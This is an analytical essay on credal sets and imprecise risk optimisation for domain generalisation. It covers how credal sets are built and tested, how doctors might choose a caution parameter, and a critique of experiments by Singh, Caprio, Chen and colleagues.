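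A third option is to allow imprecision at the upper level. De Cooman (1999), in *Lower Desirability Functions*, notes that most hierarchical models are precise at both levels and proposes one in which the upper level gives only lower probabilities. He proves that the precision of the lower level makes no difference to certain consequences for action. In the example, an engineer might say only that the next hospital resembles hospital 3 with a probability between 0.2 and 0.5. Averaging then produces a set of distributions, and f and g are unranked again. A hierarchical model therefore reduces the set to a single distribution only if its upper level is precise.

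### Whether a distribution over domains assumes identical data

Singh and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from Walley's argument. They write that assuming a distribution over domains is equivalent to assuming independent and identically distributed (IID) data. If so, the methods of Blanchard and colleagues and of Eastwood and colleagues would rule out by assumption the problem they were designed to solve.

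The claim is correct if each new domain supplies a single patient. Drawing a hospital from Q, then one patient from that hospital, and repeating both steps produces independent draws from the average distribution P̄. It fails when a hospital supplies several patients, because they share whatever is particular to that hospital. With the three hospitals equally likely, the probability that f misdiagnoses two patients at the same new hospital is

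(0.10² + 0.12² + 0.40²)/3 = 0.061.

Independent draws from P̄ would give 0.207² = 0.043. The patients have the same distribution but are not independent.

This affects how much an engineer can learn. If 30,000 patients were independent draws from P̄, her estimate of f's average error rate would have a standard error of about 0.002. If they come from three hospitals drawn from Q, the standard error is about 0.10, as calculated earlier. Blanchard and colleagues also exploit the dependence among a hospital's patients by using other patients' unlabelled records to learn about the hospital, which would be pointless if the patients were independent draws from a known P̄. Replacing Q with P̄ would also leave Eastwood and colleagues with one risk instead of a distribution of risks.

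Walley's argument treats a second-order distribution as a person's belief and concerns what that person is disposed to do. Eastwood and colleagues instead use Q to describe the sampling process that produces training and test domains. An engineer can accept that description without claiming to know Q. She may then consider several candidates for Q, each of which gives an average distribution, and so have a set of distributions to guard against.

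These methods assume that the hospitals are independent draws from the same Q. This is an IID assumption about domains rather than individual examples, and it can be wrong. An engineer with records from 300 European hospitals might estimate Q for Europe accurately and still know little about the error rate in a rural clinic on another continent.

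## How the credal set is built and whether it contains the deployment domain

Every guarantee over a credal set assumes that the set contains the deployment distribution. Caprio and colleagues list this assumption among the limitations of credal learning theory and leave it to future work to prove that a set built from data probably contains the new distribution. They defend the assumption as weaker than the usual one in statistics, that a single fitted distribution is exactly right. How much weaker it is depends on how the engineer builds the set.

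### Mixtures of the training domains

Singh and colleagues note that one line of work on learning from several domains assumes that the deployment distribution lies in the convex hull of the training distributions. For example, suppose there are three kinds of patient, and that a patient's kind determines both the X-ray and the diagnosis. An engineer fits a distribution to each of four datasets. The probabilities below come from an example by Caprio and colleagues, with the patients added here for illustration.

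| Dataset | Kind 1 | Kind 2 | Kind 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.15 |

The hull is a triangle because dataset 4 is a mixture of one sixth dataset 2 and five sixths dataset 3. A new hospital where half the patients are of kind 1 is outside the hull, since no mixture gives kind 1 a probability above 0.40.

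A new camera or drawing style is a more serious problem, because an event with probability zero in every training domain also has probability zero in every mixture of them. Suppose a model learns to recognise animals from photographs and cartoons and must then work on pencil sketches. Every mixture of the two training domains contains only photographs and cartoons, so the sketches are at total variation distance 1 from the hull, the largest distance possible. Adding more photographs and cartoons would not reduce that distance.

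The model may still work on sketches, for instance if it has learned to recognise outlines, but a bound that holds across the hull is no reason to expect this.

### Contaminating each fitted distribution

Caprio and colleagues enlarge the hull by adding ε-contamination. The engineer chooses a number εᵢ for each fitted distribution Lᵢ, forms all the distributions

(1 − εᵢ)Lᵢ + εᵢR, where R can be any distribution,

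and takes the convex hull of the results. If a tenth of a new hospital's images come from an unfamiliar scanner and the rest follow L₁, then ε₁ = 0.1 is enough to include it. If all the images come from that scanner, ε₁ has to be 1, and the set then contains every distribution.

In the example, ε is 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.25 for datasets 1 to 4. The lowest probability of kind 1 is 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09, from dataset 3, and the highest is 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 = 0.58, from dataset 2. The same calculation gives a range of 0.08 to 0.82 for kind 2 and 0.09 to 0.68 for kind 3.

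Caprio and colleagues claim that the hull of the contaminated sets equals the set of all distributions that respect these lower bounds, including the bounds for pairs of kinds. This is false for their own numbers, because the distribution (0.58, 0.33, 0.09) respects every bound but is not in the hull. The only member of the hull that gives kind 1 a probability of 0.58 is (0.58, 0.14, 0.28), which is dataset 2 with all its contamination on kind 1. Later in the paper, they correctly state that the set of all distributions above a lower envelope can be larger than the credal set that produced the envelope.

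The claim does hold for a single contaminated distribution. If P(A) is at least (1 − ε)L(A) for every event A, then (P − (1 − ε)L)/ε is a probability distribution and can serve as R. With several distributions, the lowest probability of kind 3 may come from one dataset and the highest probability of kind 1 from another, and the bounds do not show that no dataset has both.

For zero-one loss, the mistake does not change the credal diameter or the number of bad models, because both depend only on the highest and lowest probabilities of single events, which are the same for the two sets. It does affect comparisons between models. If model a misclassifies only patients of kind 1 and model b only those of kind 3, the error rate of a exceeds that of b by at most 0.30 over the hull, but by as much as 0.49 over the larger set.

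### Plausibility contours

Another construction comes from Dempster–Shafer theory, which assigns probability mass to sets of outcomes as well as to single outcomes. *Reasoning with random sets* gives the standard definitions. The belief in an event A, which is its lower probability, is the total mass of the sets that lie within A. Its plausibility, which is its upper probability, is the total mass of the sets that overlap with A. For example, suppose there are three possible diagnoses, and a blurred X-ray supports "pneumonia or fluid" with mass 0.6 and leaves all three open with mass 0.4. Pneumonia then has belief 0 and plausibility 1.

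Caprio and colleagues derive plausibilities from the fitted distributions in three steps:

1. For each kind of patient, take the highest probability in any dataset. This gives (0.4, 0.8, 0.6).
2. Divide by the largest of these numbers, 0.8. This gives (0.5, 1, 0.75), the plausibility contour.
3. Keep every distribution that gives each kind at most its plausibility.

Caprio and colleagues call it "quite plausible" that the next distribution lies in this set because its bounds are not very strict. The bounds are so loose that the set contains both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5), which never produce the same kind of patient. The credal diameter is therefore 1, and any error bound that adds the diameter is useless. Much of the looseness comes from step 3, which limits the probability of each single kind but not of pairs. The usual mass function with this contour puts 0.25 on kind 2 alone, 0.25 on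 "kind 2 or 3" and 0.5 on all three. The belief in kind 2 is then 0.25, whereas their set allows it a probability of 0.

For continuous data, the same recipe can produce an empty set. A normal density with standard deviation 0.1 has a peak of about 4. Dividing by the peak leaves a curve with an area of 0.25, and no probability density can lie below it, because a density has area 1. Recording the same measurements in units a hundred times smaller would make the set non-empty.

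The table compares the four sets built from the same data. The second column gives each set's share, by area, of all distributions over the three kinds. The last column gives the range of the difference in error rate, a minus b.

| Set | Share of all distributions | Diameter | Error of a minus error of b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex hull | 9% | 0.70 | −0.30 to 0 |
| Hull after contamination | 35% | 0.74 | −0.44 to 0.30 |
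| All distributions above the lower bounds | 46% | 0.74 | −0.59 to 0.49 |
| Plausibility contour | 69% | 1.00 | −0.75 to 0.50 |

Model a is at least as good as b everywhere in the plain hull, so the engineer can discard b. Each larger set is more likely to contain the next hospital's distribution, but leaves a and b unranked.

### Lower probabilities from frequencies

An engineer can also use the frequencies in the data instead of fitting distributions. In another example by Caprio and colleagues, the first dataset contains three 4s, three 5s and three 6s, and the second contains six 5s and two 6s. They set the lower probability of each number to its lowest frequency among the datasets where it occurs: 1/3 for 4, 1/3 for 5 and 1/4 for 6. They leave out zero frequencies because otherwise any number missing from one dataset would have a lower probability of zero, which they regard as neglecting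 evidence.

But this rule excludes some of the data the engineer used to build the set. The second dataset contains no 4s, yet every distribution in the credal set gives 4 a probability of at least 1/3. If the datasets do not overlap at all, no distribution satisfies the bounds. For instance, if one dataset contains only 4s and the other only 5s, both numbers have a lower probability of 1. This is the normal case for X-rays, because records from different hospitals rarely match exactly. Counting the zeros would remove the contradiction and, in the first example, give 4 a range from 0 to 1/3.

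The observed records together receive a lower probability of 1, so every distribution in the credal set assigns probability zero to any X-ray that is not in the training data. Raw frequencies are therefore suitable only for data with a few possible values, such as age bands or test results. Images need some model that relates new examples to old ones.

### Extrapolation and interventions

Krueger and colleagues go beyond mixtures by allowing negative weights on some training domains, and V-REx is a practical version of this idea. At each corner of their extended hull, every domain but one has the lowest permitted weight. In one of their examples, there are two independent binary features. The first has a frequency of 0.4 or 0.6 and the second 0.1 or 0.9, and each of the four domains has a different combination of these frequencies. If the lowest weight is −0.1, one corner gives the domain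 with frequencies 0.6 and 0.9 a weight of 1.3. The first frequency then rises to 0.64 and the second to 1.06, which is not a valid probability. Extrapolation therefore reaches far in directions where the training domains already differ widely and hardly moves in others. It also can't reach a new camera, because an event with probability zero in every training domain still has probability zero after any reweighting.

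Causal methods define the credal set by what could change. Singh and colleagues describe the credal set in invariant causal prediction as the distributions that hypothetical interventions on a causal model would produce. For Colored MNIST, an engineer might assume that an intervention can change how often colour agrees with the label, but not how shape relates to the label. The set then contains a distribution for every level of agreement from 0 to 100 per cent.

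The table compares four credal sets for Colored MNIST, where colour matches the label in 80 per cent of images in the first training domain, 90 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the test domain. An ε-contamination set around the first training domain includes the test domain only if ε is at least 0.875, because matching images are an eighth as common in the test domain.

| Set | Contains the test domain | Worst error of colour rule | Worst error of shape rule |
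|---|---|---|---|
| Hull of the training domains | No | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| First training domain, contaminated with ε = 0.875 | Yes | 0.900 | 0.906 |
| Extrapolation with lowest weight −7 | Yes | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Interventions on colour | Yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |

Worst-case training can fail even when the credal set contains the deployment domain. The contaminated set contains the test domain, but worst-case training over it would still choose the colour rule. Under zero-one loss, any model that can make a mistake has a worst-case error of (1 − ε) × its original error + ε, so contaminating a single distribution never changes how these models rank. Extrapolation and interventions lead to the shape rule because they allow colour to change while keeping the link between shape and label fixed.

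Only causal sets can include a new scanner without including everything else, and only if the engineer can say what the scanner changes. For example, she might assume that it alters brightness and contrast but not the visible anatomy, and include all images altered in this way. If the real scanner also prints a marker in one corner, the set does not contain its images.

### Unbounded losses and bulk-calibrated sets

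Contamination can make the worst-case risk infinite if the loss has no upper limit. Suppose a shop pays 3 for each unsold unit and 8 for each unit it is short. If demand has no upper limit, even 1 per cent contamination can put a probability of 1 per cent on a demand of a million, a billion or more. The worst-case expected cost is then infinite for every order size, so the shop can't use it to choose how much to order.

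Chen and colleagues call the bounded region to which they confine the contamination the bulk. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the training records into two parts.
2. Use one part to fit a score for how unusual a record is, such as its distance from the centre relative to the spread of the data. The records with a score of at most t then form an ellipsoid.
3. On the m records in the other part, find the smallest t at which the share of scores of at most t reaches 1 − γ + √(log(2/δ)/(2m)).
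4. Choose the decision that minimises (1 − ε) × the average loss in the bulk + ε × the largest loss in the bulk.

If the shop's fitted demand is always 10 and the bulk runs from 0 to 20, the best order is 10 for ε below about 0.27. For larger ε, the best order is about 14.5, the amount at which a demand of 0 and a demand of 20 would cost the shop the same.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bulk contains at least a share 1 − γ of the training distribution. For γ = δ = 0.05 and m = 3,000 selection records, the bulk must contain about 97.5 per cent of the records to guarantee 95 per cent of the distribution. At these values of γ and δ, the guarantee requires at least 738 selection records, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may be too many for small datasets.

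The guarantee for the bulk concerns the training distribution. For deployment, Chen and colleagues prove a bound with an additional term for losses outside the bulk. In one version, this term is at most the root-mean-square loss at deployment multiplied by

√[(1 − ε*)γ + ε*u],

where ε* is the true share of contamination and u is the part of the contamination that falls outside the bulk. With γ = 0.05 and ε* = 0.1, the multiplier is 0.21 if all the contamination is inside and 0.38 if all of it is outside. For a new camera whose images all fall outside the bulk, it approaches 1 and the bound becomes trivial. Chen and colleagues also state that training data alone cannot identify ε*. An engineer can therefore calibrate the bulk from old records, but has to choose the amount of contamination in some other way.

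Chen and colleagues tested the method in three experiments. One was a simulated ordering problem with five products, in which the training demand had heavy tails and 0, 10 or 20 per cent of the test cases came from a separate distribution of demand spikes. With spikes, the method had the lowest average of mean cost and standard deviation, compared with three methods based on Kullback–Leibler divergence and one based on Wasserstein distance. Without spikes, a large ε made the method too cautious, though at its best setting it was about as good as the others. The method took 1.3 seconds in total, against 1.7 to 3.6 for the divergence methods and 23.5 for the Wasserstein method. Chen and colleagues reported test results for a range of tolerances, so this experiment shows how well the method can do with good settings, but not whether a user could find those settings beforehand.

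The housing experiment is closer to domain generalisation. Chen and colleagues trained linear models on the eastern half of a dataset of Californian house prices, tested them on the westernmost fifth and discarded the band between them. They chose ε by cross-validation on the eastern data alone.

| Method | Mean absolute error | Mean error on the worst 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Bulk-calibrated set | $107,000 | $239,000 |
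| Wasserstein DRO | $123,000 | $265,000 |
| ERM | $127,000 | $277,000 |
| CVaR | $130,000 | $272,000 |
| Ridge regression | $132,000 | $277,000 |

They attribute part of the method's success to the shape of the bulk, which combines an ellipsoid of house features with a separate interval of prices. The contamination can then pair any features in the ellipsoid with any price in the interval, which allows for a different relation between features and prices in the west. A single ellipsoid over features and prices would build in the relation from the east. The experiment shows that training on this credal set reduced the error in the west, but not that the western distribution lies in the set.

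The third experiment, on classifying online comments, adds contamination to group DRO. Accuracy rose from 45.6 to 51.6 per cent on the worst of 16 groups, and from 77.0 to 82.8 per cent on average. Ordinary group DRO trained without the unusual records reached 45.3 per cent on the worst group, so removing those records does not explain the gain. The credal set here includes every mixture of the groups plus some contamination. The test groups also occur in training, so the experiment does not involve a new domain. The worst-group accuracy of 51.6 per cent is also close to guessing on a two-class problem.

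### Testing membership with data from the new domain

Once a new hospital has supplied some records, the engineer can test whether its distribution lies in the convex hull of the old hospitals' distributions. Chau, Schrab and colleagues develop methods for this in *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). Their basic test checks whether a distribution belongs to a credal set, using samples from that distribution and from the distributions at the corners of the set. It uses part of the data to find the mixture of corner distributions closest to the new sample, and the rest to check whether the remaining difference is larger than chance would produce.

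The test of whether one credal set lies within another applies the basic test to each corner of the first set. Checking the corners is enough because the second set is convex. With three corners and an overall limit of 5 per cent on false alarms, each test has a limit of about 1.7 per cent. These limits hold approximately for large samples.

On Colored MNIST, a sample of unlabelled images would be enough to reject the hypothesis that the test domain lies in the hull of the training domains. Colour and shape agree in 65 to 70 per cent of images under every mixture of the training domains, but in only 30 per cent of the test images. In a sample of 100 test images, the expected share would be about seven standard errors below 65 per cent. Unlabelled data would not show that a hospital lies outside the hull if its X-rays were familiar and only its labelling standards differed.

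When the sample is small, failing to reject membership is only weak evidence that the deployment domain lies in the hull. Suppose colour and shape agreed in 50 per cent of the new images, which is also outside the hull. With a sample of 20 images, a test at roughly the 5 per cent level would fail to detect this about six times in ten.

### What an engineer can check before deployment

In domain generalisation, the engineer has no records from the new hospital, but she can test the method on the old ones by leaving out one dataset, building the credal set from the others and checking whether the omitted one lies inside. The results are poor for the four datasets of Caprio and colleagues. The hull of three datasets contains the fourth only when dataset 4 is left out. With contamination, the hull contains the omitted dataset in two of the four cases, datasets 2 and 4. The plausibility set also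 contains it in two cases, datasets 3 and 4, despite the set's size.

This check is somewhat pessimistic, because each trial set uses only three datasets. For the plain hull, the result is also predictable, since a corner never lies in the hull of the remaining points. Even so, the result casts doubt on the claim that the next distribution very plausibly lies in the set.

Caprio and colleagues also refer to conformal methods for checking membership. Chen and colleagues explain that the usual conformal guarantee covers the next record with a stated probability, while their bulk has to contain a stated share of the distribution with high confidence. Both guarantees concern records from the old hospitals, so neither shows that a new hospital's distribution is in the credal set.

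The engineer could instead treat whole hospitals as the exchangeable units. If she scores each of the d training hospitals and the new one by how much it differs from the rest, the new one has the highest score with probability at most 1/(d + 1), assuming no ties. With three training hospitals, she can be only 75 per cent confident that the new hospital is no more unusual than the most unusual old one. She would need nineteen training hospitals to be 95 per cent confident. The argument fails if the new hospital differs systematically from the old ones.

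Caprio and colleagues suggest updating the credal set as new data arrive, as some health systems do with their own records. This can improve the set for later hospitals, but the first hospital whose distribution lies outside the set may already be using the model by the time its records show the problem.

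## Whether the user of a model can choose its attitude to risk

Imprecise risk optimisation (IRO) lets the operator of a model set a parameter, λ, to choose a point between average-case and worst-case performance. How useful this is depends on who ought to decide how cautious the model is, and on whether an operator such as a doctor can express her attitude to risk as a number.

### Who should decide

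Singh and colleagues want the doctor to choose how cautious the model is, because caution is partly a value judgement. Clinical research supports this view of caution. According to *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, nobody can calculate the best threshold for calling a patient "high-risk" from patient data alone, because it depends on the harm of a false alarm and the benefit of a correct one, which vary with the clinical context. For example, doctors seeing patients in an office wanted a flu test once the probability of flu reached 5 per cent in one study. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* later found a higher threshold among clinicians working by telehealth, probably because finding out more meant asking the patient to come in.

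In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Thoma (2022) asks whether an artificial agent should act for its individual users or for the designers and regulators who control many such agents at once. She considers two arguments that it should act for its users. The first is that a company or government should perhaps not impose one answer where reasonable people disagree about a trade-off. The second is that it seems unfair to blame users for choices they could not control and that make sense only from the designer's position. This assumes that users are the only people anyone could plausibly blame, which is disputed.

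But Thoma also argues that a designer should be neutral about risk, because this almost certainly gives better results over many decisions. Suppose a company supplies 300 hospitals of equal size, each equally likely to resemble hospital 1, 2 or 3 from the earlier example. In a single hospital, model f makes fewer mistakes than model g with probability two thirds. Across all 300, it makes fewer mistakes in total with probability 0.97. The company would therefore choose f, although about 100 hospitals would then have an error rate of 0.40 instead of 0.24.

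This calculation assumes that the probabilities are known and that the hospitals' errors are independent. Thoma limits her argument to cases with precise probabilities, which the engineer in domain generalisation lacks. If all 300 hospitals later buy the same new scanner, their errors will no longer be independent, so they will not average out.

Patients do not choose the model's attitude to risk in either case. *Ethical risk for AI* (2025) counts people as at ethical risk if they depend on someone else's decisions about a system's characteristics. The argument for letting the doctor choose is therefore that she knows her patients and answers to them, which is weaker than the argument that the people who bear the risk choose it.

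### What a value of λ means

Singh and colleagues concede that operators may struggle to state their λ. A treatment threshold at least has a plain meaning: a doctor who treats at a 5 per cent probability of disease accepts up to 19 unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. The nearest equivalent for λ is the limit it puts on the weight of any one training domain. With d domains and a largest permitted weight w,

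λ = 1 − 1/(dw).

A doctor who thinks no training hospital should get more than half the weight needs λ = 1/3 if there are three hospitals and λ = 0.8 if there are ten, so she could not use the same setting for products trained on different numbers of hospitals.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found a similar problem within one product. The model scores patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Catching 60 per cent of cases required an alert threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, even though each site used a version fine-tuned on its own records. At those thresholds, 13 per cent of the patients flagged at Michigan had sepsis, compared with 25 per cent at Emory. The study shows that a hospital may need local results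 to know what effect a setting has, although an alert threshold is not a λ.

The more basic difficulty is that λ orders the training domains by how badly the model does in them. Suppose hospital 3 is the hardest because its staff label X-rays carelessly, while the new hospital differs because it has a new scanner. Raising λ puts more weight on hospital 3, which doesn't specifically prepare the model for the new scanner. If f had an error rate of 0.14 at the new hospital and g had 0.30, choosing the more cautious g would more than double the number of mistakes.

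Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the link between a particular domain and a level of risk "remains ambiguous". They advise λ = 0 for users who expect data like the majority of the training domains, and λ close to 1 for users who are unsure or expect something rarer. Users who follow this advice choose λ according to their beliefs about the new hospital. A very cautious doctor who is confident that her patients are typical would have to choose λ = 0, the least cautious setting. Which domains form the majority also depends on where the engineer happened to collect data.

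### Finding out what the operator wants

The engineer could avoid asking for a number by showing the operator what each setting does. In the earlier problem of predicting hospital stays, the best predictor at each λ has these squared errors:

| λ | Predicted stay | Hospitals 1 and 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 days | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 1/6 | 3.2 days | 1.44 | 3.24 |
| 1/3 and above | 3.5 days | 2.25 | 2.25 |

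A manager can choose a row of the table without knowing what conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is. The table also shows that moving the dial within its upper two thirds changes nothing, which she could not have guessed from the scale.

Doctors already use something similar for treatment thresholds. Decision curve analysis plots the net benefit of a prediction model over a range of thresholds, and *Optimizing Clinical Decision Making with Decision Curve Analysis* labels that axis "preference". *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* explains that the user only has to specify a reasonable range. A range would often be enough for λ too. Model g has a lower CVaR than f at every λ above 0.13, so a doctor who considers any λ from 0.2 to 0.6 reasonable can choose g without settling on an exact value.

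The engineer could also ask a doctor to choose between pairs of models. If she prefers f to g, her λ appears to be below 0.13, and further pairs would narrow the range. But she may prefer f because her patients resemble those of hospital 1, however cautious she is. The engineer could ask her to imagine that her hospital is equally likely to resemble any of the three, so that her answer reflects only her attitude to risk.

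Singh and colleagues suggest that elicitation may produce a probability distribution over λ. The operator then needs a rule for using it. Suppose a doctor gives λ = 0 a probability of 0.8 and λ = 0.5 a probability of 0.2. Her average λ is 0.1, at which f is better. If she averages the CVaRs instead, g is better, because its average is lower (0.223, against 0.227 for f). The second calculation reflects her uncertainty better, because f is worse than g at λ = 0.5 by much more than it is better at λ = 0.

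### How well people state their attitude to risk

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) reviews how economists measure people's attitudes to risk, to see how AI agents could match those of their users. In one standard test, people make ten choices between a safe bet that pays $2.00 or $1.60 and a risky one that pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher prize in each bet rises from 10 per cent in the first choice to 100 per cent in the tenth. Someone who cares only about the expected payment switches to the risky bet at the fifth choice. Between 56 and 81 per cent of participants, depending on the experiment, were more cautious than that.

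Measurements of a person's attitude to risk do not transfer well between settings. People are more cautious with real money than they say they would be, especially when the stakes are high. Different methods even give conflicting results about which of two people is more cautious. In a survey of about 22,000 Germans, people's self-reported willingness to take risks in areas such as driving, health and finance correlated at only about 0.5. However, asking people how willing they are to take risks in general gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall tendency. Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore recommend starting with such a question, answered from 0 to 10, then sorting users into a few broad categories and offering each category a ready-made profile.

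A doctor takes risks on behalf of patients, so studies of lotteries are only indirect evidence of her attitude to risk. The closest clinical research is on action thresholds, the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor would act. Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) write in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* that few existing methods give satisfactory results or have entered clinical practice. They try out a procedure in which a group of clinicians reaches a consensus. For tuberculosis, which doctors often have to treat without a firm diagnosis, *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* found only five relevant studies.

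Boland and Lehmann (2010), in *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations*, infer doctors' thresholds from the treatments they recommend rather than asking them for probabilities, which doctors estimate poorly. It would be hard to infer λ in the same way, because a doctor's treatment decisions show how she weighs a missed case against a false alarm, but not how she would weigh a model's failure in one hospital against its success in two others.

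### Rewarding an honest set of forecasts

Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) study how to reward a forecaster for honestly reporting an imprecise forecast, which is a different problem from letting a model's user choose an attitude to risk. For example, a forecaster might believe that the probability of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7, and a decision-maker wants to reward her for reporting that interval. The reward must make the honest report at least as good as any other under every probability in the interval. Singh, Chau and Muandet prove that only a constant reward does this for all possible beliefs, and a constant reward gives no incentive to be honest.

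If the decision-maker explains how she will use the interval and pays the forecaster a share of the benefit from her decision, the forecaster never loses by being honest, but may not gain either. For example, if the decision-maker acts on the midpoint, reporting exactly 0.6 leads to the same decision and payment as reporting an interval centred on 0.6.

The proposed solution is for the decision-maker to draw the weights on the two ends of the interval at random after she receives the report. The forecaster knows only the distribution of the weights. One draw might lead to a decision based on 0.52 and another to one based on 0.68, whereas a report of 0.6 would always lead to the decision for 0.6. When the forecaster's own beliefs are combined with the same weights, the full interval is now the best report. This works only if the decision responds to small changes in probability. Someone who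 takes an umbrella whenever the probability of rain exceeds 0.3 would take it at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7, so the forecaster would have no reason to distinguish them.

The method reveals what the forecaster believes, but it assumes that the decision-maker already knows how she wants to combine forecasts, so a doctor cannot use it to find her λ. It also requires the engineer and the doctor to communicate. If they can do so before training, the engineer can train for the doctor's preferred criterion and does not need IRO. Singh, Chau and Muandet leave applications to machine learning for future work.

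### A fixed setting, a menu or adaptation

The dial has three main competitors.

| Approach | Main costs | Who sets the level of caution |
|---|---|---|
| IRO | Longer training, tests at many settings | Operator |
| Fixed cautious setting | Extra errors in ordinary hospitals | Developer |
| Menu of models | One training run and one set of tests per model | Developer sets the options, operator picks one |
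| Adaptation | Data, computation and monitoring at every hospital | Nobody directly |

A model with a fixed cautious setting is what Clatterbuck and colleagues call an off-the-shelf tool. Responsibility is clearest in this case, since the developer chose the setting and hospitals could not change it. Developers also have an incentive to be cautious, because a reckless product exposes them to lawsuits and damages their reputation. Hospitals that resemble hospital 1 or 2 receive g instead of f, which results in ten more errors per hundred patients.

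A small menu loses little in the hospital-stay problem. With only two models, which predict 3.0 and 3.5 days, an operator who picks the better one for her λ has a CVaR at most 3 per cent above the best possible. Adding a third model, at 3.25 days, reduces this to 0.7 per cent. A menu also fits the evidence that people can place themselves in broad categories but not on a fine scale. It makes it possible to test every model before release and record which one a hospital chose. Large networks may need more models to cover the range well, and having to train each one separately would strengthen the case for IRO.

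Adaptation adjusts the model to unlabelled X-rays from the new hospital instead of asking the user about their attitude to risk. It usually does this by training the model on an auxiliary task that needs no labels. Singh and colleagues cite a finding that this improves a model only when the auxiliary objective is aligned with the main one. For example, some methods train the model to be more confident about the new images. If the model relies on a printed marker that means the opposite at the new hospital, it may become more confident in its wrong answers. Adaptation also leaves the hospital using a version that nobody tested before release, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for an error.

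### A hospital that chooses λ = 0

The extended Colored MNIST experiment of Singh and colleagues shows what can go wrong. In a medical analogy, the coloured digits are X-rays and the colours are stickers that technicians add. A red sticker nearly always means a healthy patient in seven of the ten training hospitals, but nearly always a sick one in one of the others. A new hospital believes it resembles the seven and sets λ = 0.

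If the hospital is right, it can expect about 96 per cent accuracy, which is IRO's result in a test domain where red always means healthy. If its technicians use the stickers the other way round, the model will misclassify most patients. Singh and colleagues do not report IRO's accuracy at λ = 0 for that case, but empirical risk minimisation, which also targets the average, scored 28 per cent. IRO with λ close to 1 scored 70 per cent.

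Caution could also have lowered accuracy. Methods that ignore colour scored about 72 per cent in the domain where red means healthy, which roughly indicates IRO's accuracy there with λ close to 1. Choosing λ = 0 therefore gains about 24 percentage points if the belief is right and loses about 42 if it is wrong. If these are the only two possibilities, the hospital should be at least 64 per cent sure of its belief before it chooses λ = 0, even if it cares only about expected accuracy.

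The model's individual predictions would not reveal the mistake, but confirmed diagnoses quickly would. In the first five confirmed cases, the model would make at least two errors with a probability of about 98 per cent if the belief were wrong, and about 2 per cent if it were right. Unlabelled images could reveal the mistake before any patient was misdiagnosed. The sticker and the anatomy point to the same diagnosis in 75 per cent of images if the hospital resembles the seven, and in 25 per cent if the stickers are reversed. Checking whether they agree in more than half of 20 images would give the wrong answer less than 2 per cent of the time.

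Once the hospital knows this, it can raise λ without retraining, which it could not do with a model trained only for the average. This works only because one training hospital also used the stickers in reverse. If the model had been trained on the original dataset's two training domains, no value of λ would have helped. The hospital chose λ, but only the engineer had records of how the training hospitals used their stickers, so the hospital could not check whether its own use matched the majority's.

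## What the experiments comparing the methods show

Singh and colleagues tested imprecise risk optimisation (IRO) on simulated regression problems, bike rentals and coloured digits. In the two regression experiments, they scored each method by its maximum regret over λ. The regret at a given λ is the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) of the method's risks across the test domains, minus the CVaR of a model trained for that λ. A low maximum regret means that the method is never much worse than the model trained for a single λ, whichever λ the operator chooses.

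### Simulated data and bike rentals

In the simulation, each domain has its own slope θ and the data follow Y = θX + noise. Singh and colleagues generated 250 training and 250 test domains, each with 100 examples. The bike data consist of 17,379 hourly records, and the task is to predict the number of rentals from the weather. Singh and colleagues divided the records into eight domains by season and year, then trained on the four seasons of the first year and tested on those of the second.

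Some of the methods compared with IRO are ordinary models trained for a single goal. Others take λ as an input, as IRO does, but draw it from a fixed distribution during training. When that distribution is uniform, the method is infinite task learning. The table gives the maximum regret, averaged over five repetitions.

| Method | Simulation, against single models | Simulation, against models with λ as input | Bike rentals |
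|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, average risk | 6.177 | | 4.81 |
| Single model, worst-case risk | 2.010 | | 0.66 |
| Single model, uniform mix of λ | 1.971 | | |
| λ as input, mostly middle values | | 1.79 | |
| λ as input, mostly high values | | 1.57 | |
| Infinite task learning | | 0.935 | 0.72 |
| IRO | 0.867 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

IRO has the lowest maximum regret in every column. It beats the single models partly because the test gives it the operator's λ, which a single model cannot use. Infinite task learning is a better comparison, since it differs from IRO only in how it chooses λ during training. That choice should not affect a flexible, fully trained network, so IRO's lower regret suggests that the networks had too little capacity or that training stopped before reaching the optimum.

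The size of this advantage is uncertain. On the bike data, the standard errors are 0.08 for IRO and 0.13 for infinite task learning, so the gap of 0.30 is about two standard errors. On the simulated data, Singh and colleagues report two values for IRO, 0.867 and 0.56, without explaining the difference. If 0.867 also applied to the comparison with infinite task learning, the gap would be 0.07, less than two standard errors. They also report that infinite task learning did better than IRO at high λ.

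The printed description of the simulation does not match the results. In the description, θ is equally likely to lie between 1 and 1.1 or between −1.1 and −1, so the positive and negative slopes balance and a flat line is close to the best prediction for both the average and the worst case. With 250 domains, a typical chance imbalance would give the average-risk model a regret of about 0.2 under squared error, but its regret in the table is 6.177. Even a line with slope 1.1 would have a regret below 5.5, so the data or the loss must have differed from the description. In a related simulation in the appendix, about two thirds of the slopes are near 0 and the rest near 1. The best slope there is about 1/3 for the average and 1/2 for the worst case, so the operator's choice between the two criteria changes which slope is best.

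On the bike data, IRO beat the models trained for a specific high λ. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the shortage of data at high λ. With four training seasons and λ of at least 0.75, a specialised model learns at each step only from the season where it currently does worst. IRO's result is the best evidence that one shared network can improve on separate ones. It also shows that the "regret" in these tables compares a method with another trained model, not with the best possible one.

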